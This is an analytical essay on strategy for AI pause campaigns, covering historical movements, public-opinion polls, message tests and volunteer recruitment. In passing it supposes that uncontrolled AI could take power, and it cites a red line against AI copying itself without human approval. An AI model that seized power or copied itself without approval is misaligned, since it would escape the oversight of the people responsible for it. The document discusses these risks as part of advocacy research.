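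In a review of the history *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) questions its claim that activists helped end the Cold War. Griffith argues that Reagan's negotiators wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles rather than freeze them. The United States ignored the call to stop deployment, stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe and then traded them for the Soviet ones. If Griffith is right, a freeze in 1982 would have taken away the bargaining chips that produced the 1987 treaty.

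But even the proposal to eliminate the missiles owed something to protesters. Reagan announced this "zero option" in November 1981. According to an account on the History News Network, a State Department official told an activist that evening that the idea had come from the banners at European demonstrations. The administration hoped to undercut the protests, and most observers thought it expected Moscow to refuse. The offer became a treaty only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner argues that Western peace groups had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying so, although a Soviet leader had good reasons to flatter them.

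The review *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018) places William Knoblauch's book between two views of the freeze campaign, one claiming that protesters forced Reagan into arms control and the other dismissing them because they missed many of their goals. Knoblauch's middle position seems the safest reading. The campaign probably made arms talks more attractive to Reagan, but Gorbachev's part in the treaty is much easier to establish.

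The dispute is hard to settle, according to David Meyer, a sociologist who has studied the freeze since his doctorate, because officials seldom admit that protesters influenced them, particularly on national security. Researchers therefore have to look for policy changes that are difficult to explain otherwise. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer also finds that concessions shrink a movement, because people see less need to march once a government appears to be managing the problem. An AI summit or a new safety agency could have the same effect while companies continued to train larger models.

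### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

European activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, but most people had barely heard of the technology until 1996. GM crops arrived in Europe that March, the same month the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it gave people a reason to doubt officials who told them their food was safe. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but barely changed in the Netherlands.

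Activists pressured supermarkets as well as governments. Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and nearly every large European supermarket followed. Shops could do this cheaply because customers gained little from GM food and had plenty of alternatives. The supermarkets then pressured food manufacturers, who pressured their own suppliers. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure a primary reason for the movement's success.

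The campaign against GM crops did not need huge crowds. Charlie Harrison, who surveyed six historians for *Go Mobilize* (2023), found no anti-GM protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of participants. Small stunts got plenty of press coverage. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading GM seed company. The protesters also had allies in the Green parties that belonged to several national governments.

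The moratorium came about through a voting rule that required a qualified majority of member states to approve new GM products. In 1997 some member states began to ban GM products that the EU had already approved, and after October 1998 the EU approved no new ones. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Nobody formally announced a moratorium. A diplomat explained to The Independent that member states could hardly say they were refusing to apply the law.

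Europe's GM moratorium ended in stages. The United States, Canada, Argentina and other countries challenged it under international trade rules. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004, after ministers failed to reach a decision. The approval covered eating the corn but not growing it. A year later ministers refused to lift several national bans, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. European farmers still grow very little GM food. In the late 2010s they grew about 100,000 hectares of GM maize, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the US.

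The European campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging case for AI campaigners, because activists beat a powerful industry without any disaster to point to. But they won only in Europe. Farmers worldwide doubled their planting of GM crops during the moratorium, from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. A regional win would help AI campaigners less, because European shoppers could still avoid GM food, but people in Europe could not avoid a superintelligence built elsewhere.

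The fears about GM food also appear to have been mistaken, since scientific reviews have found the approved crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. A movement can evidently succeed even when its claims are wrong, which is a reason to judge the case for an AI pause separately from its popularity.

### Restraint without a mass movement

Governments began to restrict human cloning within weeks of the announcement in February 1997 that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and no mass movement had to push them. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in early March, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty banning it the following January. But the UN's 2005 declaration is not binding, and the US Congress has never passed a national ban, largely because legislators could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for medical research.

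Cloning a person offered no military advantage and very little profit, and most people found the idea repellent. Da Rui and Fournes point out that the incentives to continue with AI are much stronger.

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg decided not to insert hybrid viral DNA into bacteria, in case the bacteria spread to people. In 1975 he organised a meeting of about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors at Asilomar in California. The conference called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments but recommended that research continue under safety guidelines, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts. The first genetic engineering company, Genentech, opened a year later, so the scientists agreed on these rules before anyone had investors to satisfy.

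Campaigners can sometimes get an experiment suspended with only a letter. Researchers at Harvard planned to fly test equipment over northern Sweden for a project on cooling the Earth with reflective particles. The Indigenous Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter, and Harvard's advisory committee suspended the flight about a month later. Harrison, in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, suspects that universities give in to such pressure more easily than companies do. He concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research.

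### Climate campaigning

Climate campaigners want governments to replace the fuels that supply most of the world's energy. They spent decades organising before the school strikes and mass disruption of 2018 and 2019, as Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* points out. Harrison credits Extinction Rebellion, which launched less than a year before Britain committed to net zero emissions, with bringing that commitment forward by one to three years. Britain's existing legally binding climate target helped the group, as did an alarming report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which the UN's climate panel published in October 2018.

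The climate movement's other results are less impressive. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, and climate policy has become a partisan issue in the United States. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid becoming similarly partisan "at all costs".

Partial success is also more valuable to climate campaigners than to AI campaigners, because every tonne of carbon left in the ground reduces warming a little. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban covering half of the world's AI developers might reduce the danger by much less than half. It might still give safety researchers more time, but only if the developers outside the ban were well behind those it covered.

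### Where AI differs

| Case | Military rivalry | Money at stake | Harm people could see | When restraint had to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Intense | Weapons contracts | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Before a war |
| GM crops | Slight | A new seed industry | None from GM food, but a severe food scare | No clear deadline |
| Human cloning | None | Very little | None in humans | Before the first birth |
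| Climate | Indirect | Most of the world's energy supply | Heatwaves, floods and fires | As early as possible, with gains at any point |
| Advanced AI | Intense | Some of the world's most valuable companies | Scams, job losses and data centres | Before anyone builds a superintelligence |

The freeze Forsberg demanded would have left neither superpower behind, because their arsenals were roughly equal. An AI pause lacks this advantage, since halting training now would leave American companies in the lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that researchers draw from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. One lesson is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China might still prefer a freeze to falling further behind, but its negotiators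 would probably want something in return.

Checking compliance would also be harder, because inspectors can find a missile launcher more easily than a better training method. The 1987 missile treaty relied on inspectors visiting sites to verify that the weapons were gone. To restrain AI, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would have to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

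The commercial stakes are probably higher than in any of the earlier cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the usual precedents involve technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful well before its development must stop. In 2023 Harrison took some comfort from a comparison with biotech companies, which had spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003, probably more than AI companies were spending at the time. That comparison is now out of date, because Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports pro-AI candidates, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million.

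AI campaigners can now point to data centres, which voters can see and which strain local electricity and water supplies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports a wave of political moratoria on data centres and opposition to them from both US parties. Data centres could make people suspicious of the whole AI industry for reasons unrelated to the danger that campaigners fear most, as mad cow disease did with GM crops. But companies may respond by building elsewhere. *From Streets to Suites* reports that when a movement in Germany opposed biotechnology, some drug companies shifted investment away from domestic projects.

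Most of these campaigns took far longer than people who expect superintelligence soon would want to wait. Eight years passed between Forsberg's speech and the missile treaty. British abolitionists took twenty years to end their country's slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery. The GM campaign went from the food scare to the moratorium in less than three years, but Harrison attributes part of that speed to groups that had been organising since the 1980s.

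### The campaigns that nobody studies

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor guide to the odds of success. Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology and ten succeed. Historians write about eight of the successes, because they changed something, and six of the failures. Someone who reads all the histories will see a success rate of 57% (eight of 14), when the true rate is 10%. This selection bias also distorts advice about tactics, because a reader may notice that every successful campaign had allies in government without learning that most of the forgotten failures had them too.

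Harrison's research shows how easily the problem arises. He deliberately looked for cases in which protest might have been influential, then estimated that it had raised the probability of the GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, of Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20 to 40, and of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. He spent only a few hours on most of the cases, though far longer on GM crops, and he has taken part in AI protests himself. His original method treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, which exaggerated their influence, and he corrected the definition after a reader pointed this out.

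Other biases make protest look less effective than it is. When a campaign stops a technology early, people may later assume that the technology was never viable. Failed campaigns can also drag on for years, which makes them easier to remember. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that useful technologies nearly always spread, but he chose examples that did spread. One is the printing press, which the Ottoman Empire held out against for more than 250 years, until 1727. People worried about superintelligence would welcome a delay that long.

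One partial remedy is to follow a single cause through its bad years as well as its good ones. Some Americans have campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1945, but Meyer finds that they have only occasionally reached a wide public. In August 2023, while a film about Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Photographs show a couple of dozen people, and the federal government made no visible response.

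Harrison's figure of 5 to 15 points for the arms treaties therefore applies to a movement that was already drawing huge crowds in New York. A donor deciding whether to fund a small group has to multiply that figure by the chance that the group will grow as large. If one group in ten does, the expected gain is 0.5 to 1.5 points, before accounting for the ways AI is harder to restrain than missiles.

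## Choosing the demand and the opening message

Randall Forsberg's call for a mutual nuclear freeze gave scattered peace groups one thing to ask for, but the version that passed the House did not commit anyone to a date. AI campaigners need a demand that attracts people and still means something after legislators have rewritten it. They also have to decide separately what to say first to a stranger. PauseAI, for example, demands a treaty, but in 2026 it ran a campaign that opened with jobs.

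### Five possible demands

Possible demands include a pause by treaty (PauseAI), a ban on superintelligence (ControlAI) and a freeze until Congress regulates AI (Irreplaceable). PauseAI's German chapter has campaigned for red lines, which are bans on particular capabilities or uses, such as letting a system copy itself without human approval. Many people outside the movement would probably settle for general safeguards, such as independent testing.

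Support is widest for the least specific demand. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security needed rules. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A pause is less popular but still has majority support. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 67% of Americans favoured a pause and 16% opposed it.

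Support for a pause depends heavily on what alternatives a poll offers. Verasight asked people only whether they supported or opposed a pause. Quinnipiac gave them four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Verasight's poll, only 36% strongly favoured a pause, fairly close to Quinnipiac's 30%. The Verasight and Quinnipiac polls were a year apart and worded differently, but together they suggest that about a third of Americans want a halt and roughly another third would accept one if offered nothing milder.

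Small changes in wording matter too. In 2023, YouGov found between 58% and 61% support for a pause, while another survey with a more neutral question found 51%.

None of these questions mentioned a treaty. The pause in Verasight's question would have lasted until stronger regulations were in place, which is closer to Irreplaceable's freeze than to PauseAI's demand. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many people must have agreed with both, so a campaigner who quotes only the first figure makes support for a pause look firmer than it is.

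| Demand | Clarity | Public support | How opponents could dilute it | Appeal to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-based pause | Clear aim, but negotiators must define which training stops | A majority in yes-or-no polls, about 30% when slowing down is an option | Sign a declaration without inspections | Low, because rival powers have to agree |
| Ban on superintelligence | Easy to explain, hard to define in law | 64% want none until scientists agree it is safe | Call the next system something else | Fairly high, since nobody has built one yet |
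| Red lines | Each line can be precise, but few people will remember a list | Little polling | Drop the lines that would cost companies most | Fairly high, because governments can adopt them one at a time |
| Freeze until Congress legislates | Clear start, unclear end | Probably similar to a temporary pause | Pass a weak law to end the freeze | Low, because companies would have to stop at once |
| General safeguards | Vague | 86% to 97%, depending on the question | Let companies write the rules | High |

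A demand for general safeguards is the easiest to weaken. In the Gallup survey, 54% thought the US government should write the rules, but 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules. A voluntary code drafted by the companies might satisfy many of the 97%.

A legislator can support a ban on superintelligence without closing anything in her own district, which may help explain why ControlAI has won over so many British lawmakers. But regulators could not tell whether a system was superintelligent until a company had built it. A workable ban would therefore have to stop companies earlier, perhaps by limiting the computing power they use for training, which would make it look more like a pause.

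Irreplaceable's freeze would give AI companies a reason to want Congress to act quickly. They can now keep training while Congress argues, but under a freeze, every month without a law would cost them money. They would also want the weakest law that could end the freeze, so campaigners would need to say beforehand what the law must contain.

### One simple demand, and the trouble with "pause"

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally around a hedged collection of policies. They chose the pause as PauseAI's single demand, though they say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. One demand is easier for volunteers to remember and repeat, although the wording can still change as they pass it on. A single demand also makes a legislator's position easier to judge. If campaigners give her ten policies, she can support the easiest one and tell constituents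 she has helped.

Transformer suggests that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only so many people. But the condition has a good reason behind it, because a company that paused alone might lose its place to a less careful one. If campaigners drop the condition to shorten their slogan, they change the policy they are asking for.

"Pause" is short, but it may be hard to win support for the word, because a pause means stopping and most people in the September polls preferred slowing down. The word also suggests that work will soon resume, whereas someone who fears extinction may want training to stay halted for decades if nobody finds a way to make it safe. Leicht's objection that a pause becomes unworkable as models advance also applies, because the word leaves unclear which systems it covers.

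Opponents can also reply that a slowdown would give China an advantage. President Trump has resisted one because he fears this, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Voters seem less concerned. In the Associated Press-NORC poll the article describes, slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Transformer calls an international treaty "relatively unattainable" because the Trump administration has damaged American influence abroad and AI companies have so much money to spend.

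Fournes and da Rui reply that nobody tries to stop the race because everyone believes it can't be stopped. They have a point about the politics, since officials will not spend time negotiating an agreement they consider impossible. But even if campaigners were confident, inspecting rival countries' data centres would still be difficult in practice.

"Keep AI under human control" may attract more support. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure this, and Humans in Control bases both its name and its demand on the idea. But any AI company can say it already does this. Campaigners could use the phrase to explain their purpose and then name the policy: governments should keep AI under human control by agreeing not to train more powerful systems until they can verify that doing so is safe.

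One test of a demand is whether a company could meet it without changing its plans. "Responsible AI" fails this test, and "slow down" might too, because the leaders of some frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown. A demand to slow down is more useful if it includes a limit that outsiders can measure.

### Testing what to say first

Campaigners may need to start with another topic before strangers will listen to the case for a treaty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

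The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

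Messages about jobs had the highest average score of any theme. Messages about children also did well and varied least in score, which suggests that the theme works with many different wordings. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last with most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which leaves out this exception.

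People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a campaigner speaking to a conservative audience might do better to talk about bioweapons than about unfairness.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result on extinction. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers took them from other subjects and acknowledge that they haven't tested them on AI.

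Another limit of the test is that it used only three messages per theme, so one bad message can drag down the average. This happened to mental health, where a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the theme's average would have been zero without it. A better sentence about extinction might have scored higher. The researchers also asked people what would make them act but did not observe whether anyone acted. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a serious problem for a campaign that wants them to write to Congress.

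The paper also suggests whom to approach, based on a different survey. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposing statements and placed themselves between the two statements in each pair. The analysts statistically combined overlapping answers into a few broad dimensions, then sorted people into 20 groups with similar views. They picked out five groups that were worried about some aspect of AI and unusually willing to take civic action. The paper concentrates on two of these.

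"Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot but fear for their own jobs, which are mostly mid-level and white-collar. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are somewhat older and richer. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. These are useful descriptions of potential volunteers, but the paper does not show how either group responded to the 18 messages. The World Guardians' concern about warfare and future generations suggests some of them might listen to a case about existential risk.

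Two of the authors work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue in the paper for mobilising the public on AI. Their negative result is more credible because they share the extinction campaigners' concern about catastrophe, but as communications specialists, they also have something to gain from finding that the usual message doesn't work.

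### Raising concern and prompting action

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reached what looks like the opposite result. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, news headlines about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim, often made by critics of extinction campaigns, that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts the public from present problems.

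The results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how worried they were, and compared those who had seen a message with those who hadn't. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would do most to make people act.

Suppose that 2 in 100 people would write to a representative without hearing any message, 4 would write after hearing about extinction and 12 after hearing about jobs. A MaxDiff test would probably rank extinction last, even though an experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message doubled the number of letters. A last place in MaxDiff therefore doesn't mean that a message puts people off, but a campaigner with 30 seconds to talk to someone should still begin with jobs.

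More worry does not necessarily lead to more action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one of eleven harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job loss 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial came closer to measuring action than the American survey did.

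Extinction was a weak opening message in both tests, but the results for jobs differed. The American test's six themes did not include the environment, so it could not have come first there. Job loss is often the harm people name first when asked about AI, yet in Britain it prompted much less willingness to act than environmental damage. Campaigners should not choose an opening message solely by what worries people most.

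In the British trial, anger predicted action but anxiety did not. People were also more willing to act if they thought the harm was happening now or cared about those it affected. A local data centre can meet these conditions because it has a visible owner and a planning meeting that residents can attend. Extinction is hard to present this way without exaggerating how much anyone knows about its timing.

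In the British trial, participants who read about the use of AI in war became more worried about extinction than those who read about extinction itself, possibly because people find a danger more believable when they can picture how it would happen. Campaigners could therefore start with a threat most listeners already understand, such as an autonomous weapon or a cyberattack, and then explain how an AI system that people can't control would make it worse.

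### PauseAI's jobs campaign

PauseAI used this approach in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which its chapters were running in mid-2026. The slogan starts with a worry many people already have and uses "not just" to suggest something worse. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. That is a sizeable audience, though still a minority of workers.

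The French chapter, though small, carried out the campaign most fully. It published a survey that Le Monde reported on and an opinion piece in Le Nouvel Obs. It held demonstrations in three cities at once, recruited six partner organisations and collected more than 70 personal testimonies. By its estimate, supporters sent more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

A volunteer still has to explain how AI that causes unemployment could also cause extinction, and the slogan only hints at the link. The most direct link is that companies are trying to build AI that could do nearly any job, which means it could also do AI research, earn money and persuade people. If its developers did not know how to control its aims, it could take power as well as replace workers. A listener who thinks that AI will only replace some office tasks will not accept this step, so the volunteer has to defend it.

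PauseAI's figures count activities and don't show how many recruits come to support a pause. Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet about jobs and 100 sign up, but a month later only 30 of them support a pause. Another 1,000 read a leaflet about extinction and 40 sign up, of whom 32 support a pause a month later. The jobs leaflet recruits more than twice as many people but slightly fewer supporters of a pause. A chapter could find out which leaflet works better by handing them out at random and asking new members a month later whether they support a pause.

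John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach their destination. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are symptoms of the same problem, a few billionaires who answer to nobody. Leicht's fear that more popular causes would take over the movement applies to this approach. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will leave out the concerns of anyone who doesn't organise.

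Both could be right, because the result depends on the laws that each concern produces. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent catastrophes. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Concern about jobs looks less promising, because the obvious remedies are retraining and wage insurance, and neither gives a government any new ability to inspect an AI system. A chapter that opens with jobs therefore needs to bring up its real demand early, which is also fairer to the people it recruits.

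### What the autumn 2026 polls changed

The American message test was almost a year old when public warnings from AI researchers brought new attention to the risk of extinction in September 2026. Afterwards, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans also accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI.

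Some other opinions barely moved. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's October poll found 64%. Pew recorded 16% as unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a side, so comparing the two polls gives no sign of a rise. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

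Anger had been growing for longer. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If anger prompts action in the United States as it did in the British trial, this increase may matter more to organisers than how many people are worried.

Salience remained much lower than concern. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October asked which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results:

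| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

A third of adults is a potentially large constituency, but people could name several issues, and most of that third probably also named the economy. When candidates disagree about both, AI may not decide how these people vote. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for everything else, including health care, the war and AI.

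Data centres made the issue more local. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters did too. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A candidate has more reason to take a position on a planned data centre than on superintelligence, though promising to build it elsewhere could satisfy many of these voters.

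These polls don't overturn the message tests, because they measure what people believe, while the tests compared how different messages affected people's willingness to act. A campaigner who knows that 73% are concerned about human survival still doesn't know whether mentioning it will lead people to write a letter. The figure could even mean that the message has lost some of its force, because most people have already heard it.

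The polls do weaken one explanation for the results, which is that people found extinction far-fetched. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that the public considered catastrophe unlikely and that there was no strong evidence of growing concern. If that was the main reason extinction messages failed, they might do better now. But more news coverage won't help if the messages failed because people dislike thinking about death or can't see what to do about the risk.

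Repeating the tests would settle much of this at a modest price. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175, plus salaries, to recruit about 1,600 participants for experiments in the United States and Britain. A new trial should include environmental harm alongside jobs and children, and record both whether people say they would write to a representative and whether they do.

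## Recruiting volunteers and training local leaders

Most people who join a movement already know someone in it. In its guide to local organising, PauseAI tells new organisers to start with friends, classmates and colleagues and to invite them to something specific, such as a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. Research on other movements supports this advice, but it also suggests that one friend is often not enough to keep a person involved.

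### Recruiting through friends

*Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) combined earlier research with two primary sources and found that whether people joined a movement depended heavily on whether they came into contact with members, had time to spare and formed emotional bonds with people already inside. Sociologists had usually looked to people's attitudes and personalities, which the paper found explained only part of who joined. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) reports a wide consensus that mobilisation spreads mainly through personal networks, with organisations and the mass media also playing a part.

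In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who took part in the 1964 Freedom Summer project with those of 241 who applied but never turned up. The volunteers, most of them white students from northern colleges, went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers there that June. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and stronger ties to other participants. Da Rui and Fournes add that strength of conviction did not distinguish the two groups.

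Everyone in McAdam's data believed in the cause strongly enough to apply, and he could only study what happened after that, so his finding doesn't show that conviction is unimportant. For an AI group, the finding is most useful when someone has already signed up for a protest or a meeting. Introducing that person to two others who are going will probably do more good than sending them another article about extinction.

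Friends can also keep people away, as can colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. Da Rui and Fournes cite later work by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, who found that a friend in a movement draws someone in when joining fits how that person already sees themselves, for instance as a worried parent.

Another drawback of recruiting through friends is that they tend to resemble each other, so a group of software engineers will mostly recruit other software engineers. PauseAI's guide suggests also asking climate groups, labour organisations and university lecturers to pass an invitation on to their members or students.

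### Why one friend may not be enough

News can spread through a single acquaintance, but the sociologist Damon Centola argues that people want to see several others they trust adopt a costly or controversial behaviour before they do so themselves. He calls this complex contagion. Da Rui and Fournes rely on his 2018 book when they argue that volunteers talking to their friends can achieve something that advertising can't.

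Suppose people will come to a protest only if at least two of their friends are going, and a chapter has ten volunteers. If each volunteer lives in a different town, nobody else in those towns has two friends in the movement. If all ten live in the same town and know many of the same people, some of those people will have at least two friends in the movement. If recruitment works this way, a chapter should build a strong group in one town before it spreads volunteers across several.

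*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) provides unusually direct evidence from an experiment that followed 849 university students in Hong Kong. The researchers offered randomly selected students HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the crowd size at a pro-democracy march on 1 July 2017, a task that required them to attend. They also varied the share of participants in each subject and year who received the offer: 0%, 1%, 50% or 75%.

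The offer raised attendance in 2017 regardless of how many classmates received it. A year later, the effect persisted only among students who had received it along with at least half of the participants in their subject and year. These students had formed more and stronger friendships with politically active people, and they were by far the most likely to follow through on a plan to march. Bursztyn and colleagues found no compelling evidence that changes in political views explained the result.

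Only 10% to 20% of students answered the survey, so half of the participants was a much smaller share of the whole class. An organiser may therefore need only a few people who know each other, rather than half of a workplace. But the marches were legal and peaceful, and they already drew tens of thousands of people. Joining 20 strangers outside an AI company's office is more awkward, so a newcomer might need more encouragement.

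PauseAI's advice to hold potlucks, game nights and drinks after meetings looks more sensible in light of this experiment. Such events don't directly influence legislators, but they give newcomers a reason to return.

### Chapters that develop leaders

Volunteers may keep coming to meetings because of their friendships without any of them learning to run one. For her 2014 book on civic associations, Hahrie Han studied two national organisations working on health and the environment. Within each, she compared pairs of local chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but differed in how well they got members involved.

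In an interview with Good Authority, Han described chapters that only mobilise, chapters that also organise, and "lone wolves", which try to gain influence through information, such as legal briefs and public comments. The most active chapters combined organising with mobilising, which The Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* describes as a key finding of Han's book. Chapters that train leaders also need to recruit people for them to lead.

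Matching the chapters ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in how friendly the towns were, but Han could not assign good leaders to chapters at random. She did use random assignment in a later study of messages. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports three field experiments in which a more personal approach made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes how an advocacy group's 3,750 members received emails and phone calls that were personalised to different degrees. The successful approaches imitated a real relationship by responding to people's goals, mentioning a shared past and inviting them to talk about themselves.

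These experiments are good evidence that a chapter should ask volunteers what they want before asking them for anything. They are weaker evidence about leadership, because attending a meeting is much easier than running a group for a year.

Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign shows that the approach can work on a large scale. By Han's count, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers, or about 73 for every leader. But the campaign had a famous candidate, a great deal of money and a fixed end date. An AI group has to keep volunteers without knowing when their work will end.

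### Founding a local group

Da Rui and Fournes describe how PauseAI's German chapter starts local groups:

1. **Find a leader.** Someone emerges among existing volunteers, or the chapter looks in AI safety groups and in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to do good.
2. **Run a first event with help.** A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans the event with people in the city, travels there and helps them to hand out flyers and advertise online.
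3. **Join a monthly call.** The new group talks to other local groups and can ask the national chapter for topics and activities. If a group's own experiment works, other groups can copy it.
4. **Track indicators.** The chapter adds the group to a table of performance measures.
5. **Plan for the leader's departure.** The national chapter takes responsibility for keeping the group stable if its leader has to leave.

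The first event can be simple. In May 2026, PauseAI (2026) invited the public in Munich to a short presentation, a discussion and a workshop, all in German.

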